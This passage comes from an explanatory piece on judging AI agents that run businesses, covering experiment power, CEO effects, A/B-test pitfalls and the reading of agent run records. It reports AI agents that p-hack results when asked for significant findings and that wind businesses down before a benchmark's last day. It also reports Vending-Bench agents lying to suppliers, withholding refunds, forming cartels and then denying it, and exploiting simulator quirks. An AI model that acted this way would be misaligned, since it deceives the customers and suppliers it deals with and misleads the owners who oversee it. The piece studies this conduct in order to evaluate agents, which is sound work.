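The researchers' explanation of the difference changed between versions of the paper. In 2024 they suggested that weaker performers had asked for help with harder problems. The abstract of the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, rules out differences in the questions or the advice and points to which suggestions the owners chose to follow. Profit and revenue figures alone couldn't have shown which explanation was right. The later explanation limits what the trial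 can show about an agent running a shop, because such an agent acts on its own ideas without an owner to select among them.

Innovation Growth Lab's *Experimental Notes* (2022) describes a far larger trial, a year-long experiment by Yizhou Jin and Zhengyun Sun with two million new sellers on an e-commerce platform. An algorithm selected training materials for each seller in the treatment group based on their business data. Only 24% of those sellers used the training, but average revenue in the group rose by 1.7%. With a million sellers in each group, the sample-size rule gives at least 80% power to detect an effect of that size, even if the coefficient of variation is 4.

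### Chief executives and luck

A trial can average over many managers, but a company's board usually has to judge one chief executive (CEO) by one record. Researchers have spent decades estimating how much CEOs matter. They usually take each firm's yearly return on assets, which is its profit divided by the value of what it owns, and estimate how much of the variation comes from the year, the industry and the firm. The additional share associated with changes of CEO is called the CEO effect.

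In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, Fitza (2014) argued that much of the share credited to CEOs could be chance. He found a CEO effect of 17.7% in data on large American firms from 1993 to 2012. He then kept the real list of firms and CEOs but replaced the returns with random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation. The CEO effect should have disappeared, but it averaged 13.3%. He subtracted 13.8%, the top of the range from his simulations, and concluded that only 3.9% could clearly be distinguished from luck.

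Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise and got 18.0% with real returns and 11.0% with random ones. Their data had 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 firms and 3,627 CEOs. After fitting an average for every firm, the method fits another 2,228 averages for the CEOs (3,627 minus 1,399). Each of these can be expected to account for 1/20,348 of the variation in random returns, which adds up to 10.9%, close to the 11.0% they found.

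Adjusted R-squared, a standard correction for the number of fitted averages, reduces the CEO effect to zero in random data but only from 18.0% to 13.0% in the real data. Fitza subtracted too much because real returns contain less pure noise than his random numbers did, so the CEO averages absorb less of it. Quigley and Graffin also used a multilevel model, which estimates how widely CEOs differ without treating the noise in each CEO's average as a real difference. It gave a CEO effect of 21.8% with real returns and 0.1% with random ones.

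Their statistical objection is convincing, but it applies only to luck that varies independently from year to year, and luck can also last for most of a CEO's tenure. Quigley and Graffin accept this and mention Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors. They argue that such events hide real differences between CEOs as often as they create false ones, so their effects should cancel out over a large sample.

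The CEO effect is a share of variance, not an average. If luck is independent of skill, their variances add, so luck that lasts for years makes the measured effect larger. If luck has a correlation of 0.5 from one year to the next, 0.25 over two years, and so on, a five-year average of luck has 45% of the variance of a single year's luck, compared with 20% if each year's luck is independent. A model that assumes independent years would attribute some of the extra variance to the CEO.

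Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that his conclusion holds under the newer methods when the assumptions about chance are more realistic. But Quigley et al. (2021) later described growing evidence that the CEO effect is meaningfully large.

The disagreement matters a lot for how much a board can learn from one CEO's record. In the multilevel model, the CEO accounts for 21.8% of the variation and 50.9% is unexplained. Once the board has allowed for the year, industry and firm, the CEO accounts for 30% of the remaining variation in single-year results. For five-year averages the share rises to 68%, if luck is independent from year to year. If only 3.9 of the 21.8 points are due to the CEO and the rest are luck, the shares fall to 5% and 22%.

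### Long records and many copies

A long run of good results is less impressive when many firms had the chance to produce one. Suppose 1,500 firms each have a 50% chance of beating the median every year, purely by luck. One or two of them will probably do it ten years in a row. If luck persists, so that a firm in the top half has a 70% chance of staying there the next year, about 30 firms will have a ten-year streak. A streak would have to last 15 years in the first case, and 28 in the second, for the chance that any of the 1,500 firms achieves it to fall to 5%.

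No agent is likely to build a record that long, because developers replace the models too quickly. Anthropic changed the model behind its office shop twice in 2025. A success story about one agent-run shop also has to be judged against all the other shops that could have been reported instead, and their number is usually unknown.

Agents have a large advantage over chief executives as subjects of study because an owner can copy them. Quigley and Graffin had to leave out every firm that had only one CEO in 20 years, because they could not separate that person's effect from the firm's. An owner can put the same agent in twenty shops at once and use the differences in profit among the shops to see how much depends on location and luck.

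The twenty shops would still share some luck, such as a recession or a wholesaler's failure. The formula for repeated measurement also applies here, with shops in place of periods and ρ as the correlation between shops. If that correlation is 0.1, the average of twenty shops has 14.5% of a single shop's variance, about the same as the average of seven independent shops, and adding more shops can't bring it below 10%. Opening the shops in different cities and seasons would lower the correlation. Using different wholesalers would too, unless the agent chooses the wholesaler and every copy of the agent picks the same one.

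## A/B tests and advertising experiments inside one business

An owner with one shop can't average results over twenty shops, but even a small shop has thousands of visitors to observe in an A/B test. Random assignment prevents confounding, even from causes nobody has thought of, but it leaves noise. One group will happen to contain more people who had already decided to buy, and only more visitors will shrink that imbalance.

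### How many visitors a test needs

The 15.7/d² rule works for visitors as it does for runs. If a share p of visitors buy, the variance of one visitor's result is p(1 − p), and the number of visitors needed for each version is

n = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / δ²,

where δ is the change in the conversion rate that the test should detect with 80% power. Suppose the small online shop converts 2% of its visitors, and its agent hopes that a new product page will raise the rate by a tenth, to 2.2%. Then p(1 − p) is 0.0196, δ is 0.002 and n is about 77,000. The two versions together need 154,000 visitors, and a shop with 200 visitors a day would wait more than two years for them.

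| Relative gain | New conversion rate | Visitors per version | Time at 200 visitors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | about 308,000 | 8.4 years |
| 10% | 2.2% | about 77,000 | 2.1 years |
| 20% | 2.4% | about 19,000 | 6 months |
| 50% | 3.0% | about 3,100 | 1 month |

(The last figure is somewhat low, because the rule uses the old page's variance for both groups.)

Few changes to a page produce gains large enough for a shop of this size to detect. *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test* recommends planning for a 5% gain on most e-commerce sites, and for 10% only when the change is big. It cites gains of 3.1% to 6.2% from changes to buttons, forms and the visibility of prices.

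A very large gain in a small test is usually a warning sign. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which a new landing page apparently raised the conversion rate by 337%. The old page had 3 conversions from 82 visitors and the new page had 12 from 75. The difference is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.01, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 1% of the time if the pages were equally good. Detecting a 10% gain over the old page's conversion rate would have taken about 41,600 visitors per version.

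The test was probably big enough to detect a true quadrupling of conversions, so its size alone doesn't show whether the result was real or luck. Luck is likelier, because Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer have been involved in tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking, Amazon and Microsoft and have never seen a change improve conversions by anywhere near that much.

A shop with too few visitors for an A/B test could try simulated ones. *AgentA/B* (2025) describes a system in which language-model agents with assigned personas browse live web pages, giving a company feedback before it tests on real visitors. This may help an owner discard a confusing page. But if simulated shoppers react differently from real ones, running thousands more sessions will make the estimate more precise without correcting that bias.

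### Revenue and the returns to advertising

A conversion rate doesn't measure the profit on each sale. If a $20 product costs the shop $14 and the agent tests a 10% discount, the profit on each sale falls from $6 to $4. With the discount, if conversion rose from 2% to 2.4%, the test would show a 20% gain, but profit per hundred visitors would fall from $12 to $9.60.

The shop can avoid this mistake by measuring revenue or profit per visitor, but those are noisier. Most visitors spend nothing, and those who buy spend different amounts. If the value of an order has a coefficient of variation of c, then for revenue per visitor

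(coefficient of variation)² = (1 + c²)/p − 1.

At a 2% conversion rate, the coefficient of variation of revenue per visitor is 7 if every order has the same value. It rises to about 10 if the standard deviation of order values equals their mean. Detecting a 10% gain in revenue then takes about 155,000 visitors per version, twice as many as detecting a 10% gain in conversion, and the small shop would need more than four years to get them.

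Large retailers have the same problem with advertising. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online advertising experiments by major American retailers and brokerages. The campaigns together cost $2.8 million, and most reached millions of customers. The standard deviation of sales per customer was commonly 10 times the mean. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical advertiser could hardly distinguish losing half its money from making a 50% profit. Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily need over 10 million person-weeks (one person-week is one customer observed for one week).

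*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, works through a typical campaign that costs 14 cents per person. Over the campaign period, the average person spends $7 at the retailer, with a standard deviation of $75, and half of any extra sales is gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the ads must bring in 17.5 cents of gross profit per person, or 35 cents of extra sales. Dividing $0.35 by the $75 standard deviation gives a standardised difference of 0.0047.

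An experiment with two million people, half of whom see the ads, has about a 95% chance of detecting an effect from such a campaign at a lenient 10% significance level. With 200,000 people, the chance falls to 26%.

Showing that ads have some effect is much easier than showing that they are profitable. Even in an experiment with two million people, the 95% confidence interval for a campaign that truly returns 25% would typically run from a loss of about 49% to a gain of about 99%. Distinguishing a 25% return from breaking even means detecting a 7-cent difference in sales per person, which takes about 18 million people in each group by the sample-size rule. Lewis and Rao caution that their results don't necessarily apply to small firms or new products. When almost nobody buys a product yet, there are few ordinary sales to obscure an ad's effect.

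Some advertisers compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't, without running an experiment. Lewis and Rao illustrate the risk of bias with an ad that costs half a cent to show to each person and earns $30 from each person it persuades to buy. The ad breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the advertiser targets people whose probability of buying was already 10% higher, they write, the bias is 600 times the effect of the ad. That multiple is correct if "10% higher" means ten percentage points. If it means a relative increase, such as from 2% to 2.2%, the bias is 12 times the effect, which still makes the comparison worthless.

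Later work hasn't solved this problem. *Advertising*, a chapter of an online marketing textbook, cites a 2019 study by Gordon and colleagues among the evidence that this kind of selection overwhelms estimates made without an experiment. *Case Studies in Advertising*, from the same textbook, explains that timing causes a similar problem. Firms tend to advertise in their best markets and peak seasons, so a campaign can look very effective in a before-and-after sales chart because the firm scheduled it for a good quarter. An agent that runs its biggest campaign every December will therefore be able to show its owner a rise in sales each year, whether or not the campaign caused it.

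### Using past behaviour to reduce noise

Some of the noise is predictable. A customer who spent $200 last quarter will probably spend more this quarter than one who spent $10, whichever page they see. A method called CUPED (controlled experiments using pre-experiment data) subtracts the predictable part, much as ANCOVA does in trials of small firms. If Y is a customer's spending during the test and X is the same customer's spending before it, the method replaces Y with

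Y − θ(X − average of X), where θ = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X).

As with ANCOVA, this multiplies both the variance and the number of customers needed by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between past and present spending. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number needed by a quarter, 0.7 by about half and 0.9 by 81%.

The subtraction doesn't bias the comparison, because X was fixed before the shop assigned the customer to a version, so its average differs between the groups only by chance. Adjusting for anything measured after the test begins is unsafe. For example, if the new page makes people browse for longer and therefore buy more, adjusting for browsing time would remove part of the effect the test is supposed to measure.

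The method helps least when a business has little traffic. If 30% of the small shop's visitors have shopped there before, with a correlation of 0.5, and the rest have no history, the variance falls by only about 7.5%, and the two-year test would end two months sooner. Lewis and Rao also adjusted for customers' earlier sales, and their confidence intervals were still very wide.

### How often a winning test is wrong

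Most ideas that companies test don't work, so a significant gain is less convincing than it looks. If a company tests 1,000 ideas and 100 of them really improve the conversion rate, tests with 80% power will detect 80 of those. Of the 900 useless ideas, 5% will produce a significant result by chance, and half of these results will look like gains, which adds 22.5 false wins. The company will therefore see 102.5 winning tests, of which 22% are false.

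Kohavi and colleagues made this calculation for success rates that companies and practitioners had reported. They treat the rates as rough estimates because each source counts success differently.

| Ideas that worked | Where the tests took place | False wins at 80% power | At 50% power | At 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | Microsoft | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| 15% | Bing | 15% | 22% | 41% |
| 10% | Netflix, Booking.com and Google Ads | 22% | 31% | 53% |
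| 8% | Airbnb's search team | 26% | 37% | 59% |

The small shop would do worse than most entries in the table. It has about 18,000 visitors a quarter, which gives a test about 16% power to detect a 10% gain. If one idea in ten works and brings a gain of that size, nearly 60% of the shop's significant gains will be false. The real gains will be overestimated, because with so few visitors a measured gain must be at least 20% to reach significance.

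Measured rates are close to these calculations. Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, studied 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform. They estimate that about 70% of the tested changes had no effect, and that 18% to 25% of results significant at the 5% level were false. At the 10% level, their estimate rises to 28% to 37%. They attribute the false results more to the large number of changes that had no effect than to low statistical power.

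Testing the winner again on new visitors removes most false gains. In the example with 1,000 ideas, a second test with the same power would confirm 64 of the 80 real gains but on average only about half of one false gain, so the false share would drop from 22% to below 1%. However, retesting doubles the traffic needed for every winner and would reject 16 real improvements. Kohavi and Chen propose extending only selected experiments, which reduces false positives with a small increase in running time.

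*In defense of false positives (why you can't fail with A/B tests)* (2014) argues that improving a website isn't a drug trial, and that a company too impatient for proper statistics is probably still doing the right thing. This is often correct when the goal is to choose a page. If one page is truly 10% better, and the small shop runs a four-week test and keeps whichever page sold more, it will pick the better page about 70% of the time. If the pages are equally good, the shop loses only the effort of building the new one, whichever it picks.

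A false win does more harm when it ends the search for something better. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018) estimate in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing* that a business then misses a 1.95% improvement for each false discovery. A false win does still more harm when the owner uses the test to judge the agent, because an otherwise harmless mistake about a page becomes false evidence that the agent's ideas work.

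### Looking repeatedly and stopping early

The 5% false-alarm rate assumes that the experimenter looks at the result once, at a sample size fixed in advance. An experimenter who keeps checking and stops at the first significant result gives luck many chances. For two equally good pages and equally spaced looks, standard calculations give these probabilities of a false alarm:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one "significant" result |
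|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

With daily checks for about three months, more than a third of tests of changes that have no effect would end in a significant result, and half of those results would look like gains. Without a time limit, a false positive would eventually be certain.

Adding metrics has a similar effect. *Product Experimentation Pitfalls, Post #3* (2018), from the testing-software company Optimizely, describes an experiment with four versions and 25 metrics. About five of those 100 comparisons should look significant even if the versions make no difference. Dividing the 5% threshold by 100 corrects for this, but detecting the same gain with 80% power then takes about 2.4 times as many visitors. An agent that names one main metric before the test avoids needing those extra visitors.

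Evidence on whether people exploit these opportunities is mixed. Berman and colleagues examined 2,101 commercial experiments, dating from 2014 according to Knowledge at Wharton, and found that about 73% of experimenters stopped their tests just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. This raised the share of false discoveries in the affected experiments from 33% to 40%.

By contrast, Miller and Hosanagar (2025), in *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing*, found essentially no evidence of p-hacking in 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on another platform. Their simulations suggest that they would have detected even a modest amount. They suggest that what firms have learned and economic incentives may explain the result. A shop doesn't benefit from a misleading test of its own page, but this incentive might not apply to an agent whose owner judges it by how many of its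 tests win.

Sequential tests allow repeated looks at the results without raising the false-alarm rate. The simplest kind fixes the number of looks in advance and requires stronger evidence at each one than a single-look test would. With five equally spaced looks, a p-value threshold of about 0.016 at every look keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. If the test runs to the end, it needs about 23% more visitors than a single-look test, but it often stops early when there is a real gain.

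Another kind, called an always-valid test or a confidence sequence, lets the experimenter check the results after every visitor and stop at any time. With 95% probability, all of its intervals contain the true difference, however many times the experimenter checks. In a common version, the interval is about one and a half times as wide as an ordinary one even at the sample size it is tuned for, so the same precision takes about 2.4 times as many visitors. An agent that checks results every hour should either use this kind of test and accept the larger sample, or commit to fewer checks.

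### When the agent runs the tests

Agents already take part in experiments on real customers. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that proposes changes to recommendation strategies and refines them over successive A/B tests. Repeated testing alone makes false wins more likely. If an agent tests twenty useless ideas, checking one metric once for each, there is a 40% chance that at least one appears to be a significant gain.

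Meta has built an agent that helps its staff retrieve and diagnose test results. Ordinary code calculates every number the agent reports, so the language model can't invent a p-value. The model can still choose misleading comparisons, as Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*. In some sessions, the agent recommended ways of searching for significance, such as removing the days with unfavourable results. One user asked it whether the new version's result was significant in any seven-day period. In a four-week test of two equal versions, checking the four separate weeks would give a 19% chance of at least one significant result, and checking all 22 overlapping seven-day periods would raise that chance.

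A search like this used to take an analyst hours, and it takes an agent seconds. Daley and colleagues therefore audit completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions made after the results came in, and tests extended after someone had seen the results. Debugging may use any data, but decisions to launch a change should use the metrics, success criteria and duration set beforehand.

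Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often such a search produces a false positive. They simulated a randomised trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice, and set every true effect to zero. They asked agents for one compelling, defensible finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time, and GPT-6-Luna did so on 97 of 99 datasets. Testing all 18 measurements once each would produce a significant result at most 90% of the time, so GPT-6-Luna probably also varied the subgroups or the statistical model.

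The calculations were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran GPT-6-Luna's chosen analyses on new datasets with no effect, only 4.1% to 5.9% of the results were significant. The false findings came from choosing an analysis after seeing the data. The request invited the agents to search and encouraged them to discuss how exploratory the finding was. The high rates therefore don't show that agents deceive people unprompted. But an owner who tells an agent to find a change that increases sales makes much the same request.

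Some agents tried to correct their own p-values for the number of analyses they had run. This didn't work, because the list of analyses they corrected for also depended on the data. Gunsilius and colleagues instead rerun the agent on many random parts of the dataset. If u is the reported p-value, a₁ is the share of reruns that choose the same analysis when its p-value is u or lower, and a₀ is the share that choose it when its p-value is higher, then

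corrected p-value = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

An agent that ignores the results when choosing an analysis will choose it equally often in favourable and unfavourable reruns, and its p-value stays the same. In an analysis of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.012. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable reruns and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, which raises the p-value to 0.030.

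In trials where the programme had no effect, the correction cut the false-alarm rate from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 reruns of the agent for each finding. When the programme had a real effect, a version with 240 reruns detected it 50% of the time, compared with 79% for a single test chosen in advance. A shop that can choose its test in advance is better off doing so, because a single test costs less and is more likely to detect a real effect.

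An agent can estimate an effect correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had two agents test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, with twenty runs each. When the instructions told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that declared it supported rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. The agent had mostly left out its rule for reaching a verdict from the estimates. Telling the agents only that the researcher opposed immigration didn't shift their verdicts. To guard against this, an owner can write the decision rule before the test, such as "keep the new page if the whole interval is above zero", and apply it to the numbers instead of relying on the agent's summary.

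*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that a review of agents' code and messages from two research projects found no sign that they had searched for significance or cherry-picked results, though 7 of 11 collaborators had expected an agent to do so. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Gunsilius and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 stuck to one analysis of a minimum-wage dataset when they asked for the most statistically compelling result. An agent's behaviour evidently depends on the model and the request, so an owner can't tell from a test of one agent whether another will cheat.

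An agent may also produce a wrong p-value without any search, by choosing an unsuitable test. Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Fisher-R1* that current agents do not reason reliably about hypothesis tests, though training on tasks with verified answers substantially improved their reasoning.

### One decision among many

Suppose the agent avoids all these mistakes. It fixes the metric and the sample size, assigns visitors at random, checks the results once and finds that the new product page raises conversion by 20%. The owner has good evidence that the new page was better than the old one for the people who visited in those months. But the result reflects almost none of the agent's other work, because comparing the two groups cancels out whatever they share. If the agent forgot to reorder the best-selling product, for example, it would be out of stock for visitors to both pages,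 and the comparison wouldn't reveal the mistake.

A test can even misjudge the page's value to the shop when both groups buy from the same stock. For example, a shop might get 10,000 visitors in a month and send half to each page. With enough stock, the old page would sell 100 units and the new one 120, but the shop has only 150 units because the agent ordered too few. The new page sells 20% faster until they run out, yet the shop would sell 150 units that month whichever page it showed to everyone.

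When two agents each design one version of a website, an A/B test compares only one run per agent, however many visitors it includes. If the owner split visitors between the versions at random, then after 100,000 visitors to each, the owner would know quite precisely which version sold more. But a second attempt by the same agents might reverse the order, and the first test can't show how often that would happen.

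Many decisions can't be split by visitor. A shop can show different prices or pages to two groups of visitors, but it can't sign a separate electricity contract for each group or hire an assistant who serves only one. Among the decisions that can be split, a shop with 200 visitors a day has enough traffic to test about two changes a year if each raises conversion by 20%. An agent running the shop may change more prices than that in one morning.

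## What reading the record of a run adds

Most of an agent's decisions in a small shop will never be A/B tested. For many of them, the saved messages, orders and notes are the only evidence. These records can also explain why the shop ended with the balance it did.

### Why a run failed or succeeded

All five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's runs in the original Vending-Bench ended with at least $476, so an owner who looked only at the balance of a failed run would have seen a loss of at most $24. That loss could have come from a cautious agent or a poor location. Backlund and Petersson read the record of the shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, and found that the agent believed its orders had arrived before they had, so its instructions to restock the machine failed. It also misremembered the condition for the business to end as ten days without sales, when it was ten days of unpaid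 fees. After searching for a support team that didn't exist, it declared the business closed. The $2 daily fee kept coming out of its account, and it tried to contact the FBI.

The owner would respond differently to each explanation. They would move the machine if the location were poor, but if the agent misreads deliveries, they would add a rule that it must check the storage list before sending anyone to restock. One record is enough to justify a rule this easy to add, although it doesn't show how often the mistake happens.

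Comparing several records can also rule out a cause. Backlund and Petersson found that every model had runs that went wrong, typically because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop of increasingly frantic messages. The models could see only their most recent 30,000 tokens, but the failures showed no clear correlation with the point at which that space filled up, which suggests that limited memory was not the cause. The Decoder's *As a virtual vending machine manager, AI swings from business smarts* describes a similar breakdown in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which wrongly concluded that a supplier had cheated it and sent increasingly dramatic legal threats.

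Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AutoVend* that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Their simulator puts one agent in charge of 20 vending machines and a shared warehouse for 180 days, and each visit to restock a machine costs money. Four of the five agents they tested earned less than a simple program with fixed stocking rules. The records showed that agents struggled to work out which actions were possible, control the money they tied up in stock, and turn what they learned into better rules. Some agents improved on a single measure without making the business grow faster, because the extra stock and visits used up the gain.

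### Running a business down before the last day

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 got high scores in CEO-Bench even though they had no customers left at the end. Claude Fable 5 came first and kept its customer base into the final week, but it also prepared for the end of the run. Chen and colleagues reprint a program that it wrote on day 469 to forecast its cash. Under the plan in that program, weekly spending on operations would fall from $35,000 to $7,000 over the last five weeks. The company's 7,061 remaining customers were worth less than they might seem, because the central forecast for the coming week was a gain of only about $8,500. The program's central forecast for the final balance was $12.60 million, and the company finished with $12.63 million.

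A fixed end date rewards this kind of winding down. If an advertisement costs k dollars and brings in a customer who yields m dollars a week after a delay of L weeks, then with w weeks left it adds to the final balance only if

m(w − L) > k.

An agent that maximises its final cash should give no value to profits after the last day. If advertising costs $60 for each new customer, and each customer brings in $5 a week after a two-week delay, it stops paying for itself 14 weeks before the end. In a business that carried on, a customer who stayed for the rest of the year would bring in $250. The same reasoning applies to repairs, answers to complaints and anything else that costs money now to protect sales later.

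Including leftover stock in the score doesn't solve the problem. In Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs tells the agent that only its final bank balance matters, so it should let the shelves empty in the last week. AutoVend's score also includes unexpired stock, valued at what the agent paid for it. A snack that expires tomorrow counts at its full purchase price, even if nobody will buy it.

A simulator can avoid a predictable last day by ending each run on a random day. If every day has a 1-in-500 chance of being the last, the agent can always expect about 500 more days and can't exploit the final weeks because it doesn't know when they are. Profit would vary more between runs of different lengths, though, so a comparison would need more runs. Another option is to let a simple fixed program manage the company for a hundred days after the agent leaves and add the cash it makes or loses to the agent's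 result.

An agent judged on each quarter's profit has an incentive to push costs into the next quarter. It could raise first-quarter profit by postponing a repair from March to April, and that quarter's accounts would show only lower costs. The owner could find the repair request and the decision to delay it in the record of the run.

### Profit from lies, withheld refunds and cartels

Some ways of making money in a simulated shop would be unacceptable in a real one. Inc. quotes Andon Labs' list of what Claude Opus 4.6 did during its tests, which included price collusion, lying to suppliers about exclusivity and lying to customers about refunds. According to Claude World, the agent listed "refund avoidance" among its successes in its end-of-year review and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. It also got a 40% price cut from a supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer that ordered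 more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It had bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

In the competitive version of the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel with its rivals. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3. The agent also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later.

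A false price in an email could be a lie or a faulty memory. Andon Labs counts it as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model when it wrote the email, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number. Applying this rule requires the record of the run, because the accounts and the email alone don't contain enough information. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda. Thirteen steps later, it told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discounted price it had asked for but not received, and the new supplier matched it.

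The final balance doesn't distinguish honest agents from dishonest ones. The table combines average balances in Vending-Bench 2 with Andon Labs' findings from the records, including those of the competitive games, and the account of Claude Opus 5 in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
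| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, joined price cartels and ignored complaints |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

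The agents at the top and bottom of the table are the two that Andon Labs cites as examples of good conduct. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that lying is unprofitable. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench: Better Alignment, Worse Performance* reports that at its highest setting, Claude Opus 4.8 used about five times as much text for reasoning as Claude Opus 4.7 did. It therefore had to condense its memory more than twice as often. This could explain its lower profit even if honesty didn't reduce it, though the post's title could suggest that the model earned less because it behaved better.

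Chance affects counts of misconduct too. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would appear about 10% of the time. The records give some further evidence of a difference. Claude Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Claude Opus 4.8 did, and the share in which it tried to coordinate was more than twice as high.

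An agent may also behave differently in a simulator than in a real shop. Claude Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated. According to *Andon Labs*, a web page of notes on Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions in the competitive version include a threat to shut down underperforming agents. An agent with real customers and milder instructions might lie less, but an owner would need records from that setting to know.

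The cash balance can also look healthy while an agent commits the business to large losses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the same credit. After a few other orders, the shop owed him $48,987 in goods. No cash had left the account, and the agent's financial alert listed the $1,000 as a "major cash injection". The agent later cancelled the orders from this promotion, after a question about whether they made financial sense.

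### Why more runs don't remove this bias

Chen and colleagues object that suppliers played by a language model can reward empty promises, which applies directly to the 40% price cut and the invented $1.00 soda. A real wholesaler might also believe such a claim once, but could check later orders and withdraw the discount. The simulator may have other quirks that an agent can exploit. Andon Labs, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, says that the model found peculiarities in how the simulator generates sales and planned around them.

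For example, an honest agent might average $9,500 in a simulator and a dishonest one $10,000, of which $1,000 comes from claims that real suppliers wouldn't accept. In a real market, the honest agent would earn $500 more. If the between-run standard deviation is $2,000, the dishonest agent's $500 lead in the simulator is a d of 0.25, and about 250 runs of each agent would give the owner an 80% chance of confirming that lead and so being confident in the wrong agent.

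Someone reading the record could estimate the bias instead. If the agent bought 3,000 sodas at $1.00 by citing an invented quote, and its last honest price was $1.35, the lie saved it about $1,050. The true figure could be lower, since an honest negotiation with the new supplier might have reached $1.20. But the estimate is enough to show that the dishonest agent's lead depends on the lie.

### When a second signal is worth using

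In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström asked when an employer who already sees an outcome should also use a second signal to set a worker's pay. His answer, now known as the informativeness principle, is that the signal is worth using if it carries information about the work that the outcome does not. If x is a shop's profit and y is a finding in the record, the condition is

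P(y | x, good work) ≠ P(y | x, poor work).

A finding from the record adds to what profit shows about the quality of the work only if, among quarters with the same profit, it is either more common or less common after good work than after poor work. Holmström was writing about people who would rather put in less effort, and an AI agent isn't paid, but the condition applies to anyone inferring the quality of work from evidence.

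In the small online shop, a quarterly profit of $1,200 raised the owner's confidence that the agent was strong rather than mediocre from 50% to only 53%. The owner then learns from the record that the agent compared several suppliers before every large order. If strong agents do this in 80% of quarters with that profit and mediocre ones do it in 40%, the finding has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the owner's confidence to 69%. Reaching 69% from profit figures alone would take about seven quarters with an average profit of $1,200.

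Some useful findings are not about the agent's behaviour. Rain is no more likely under a good manager than a bad one, but a $1,200 profit in a very wet quarter is better evidence of good management than the same profit in a dry one. The condition covers this case because it holds profit fixed. A finding that only restates the profit, such as the same figure in another currency, adds nothing.

The owner can't determine from the principle alone how much weight to give a finding, or whether it will stay informative. If the owner starts choosing agents by how often they compare suppliers, an agent may learn to request three quotes every time and ignore them. The finding then becomes as common in poor work as in good work, and its likelihood ratio falls to 1.

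### How accurate the readers are

Reading the record helps only if the reader can tell good work from bad, and experts are often poor at predicting business results. McKenzie and Sansone (2019), in *Predicting entrepreneurial success is hard*, studied a business-plan competition in Nigeria. The judges' scores did not correlate with a business's survival, employment, sales or profits three years later. A few facts about the entrepreneurs, such as age, ability and type of business, predicted results slightly better. Machine learning did not noticeably improve the predictions, and no method predicted much.

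Noise in the results can explain only part of this. If only 30% of the variation in a single profit figure reflects lasting differences between businesses, a judge who ranked those differences perfectly would have a correlation of √0.3, or about 0.55, with that figure. A judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the lasting differences would have a correlation of about 0.27 with the profit figure, which is still not close to zero.

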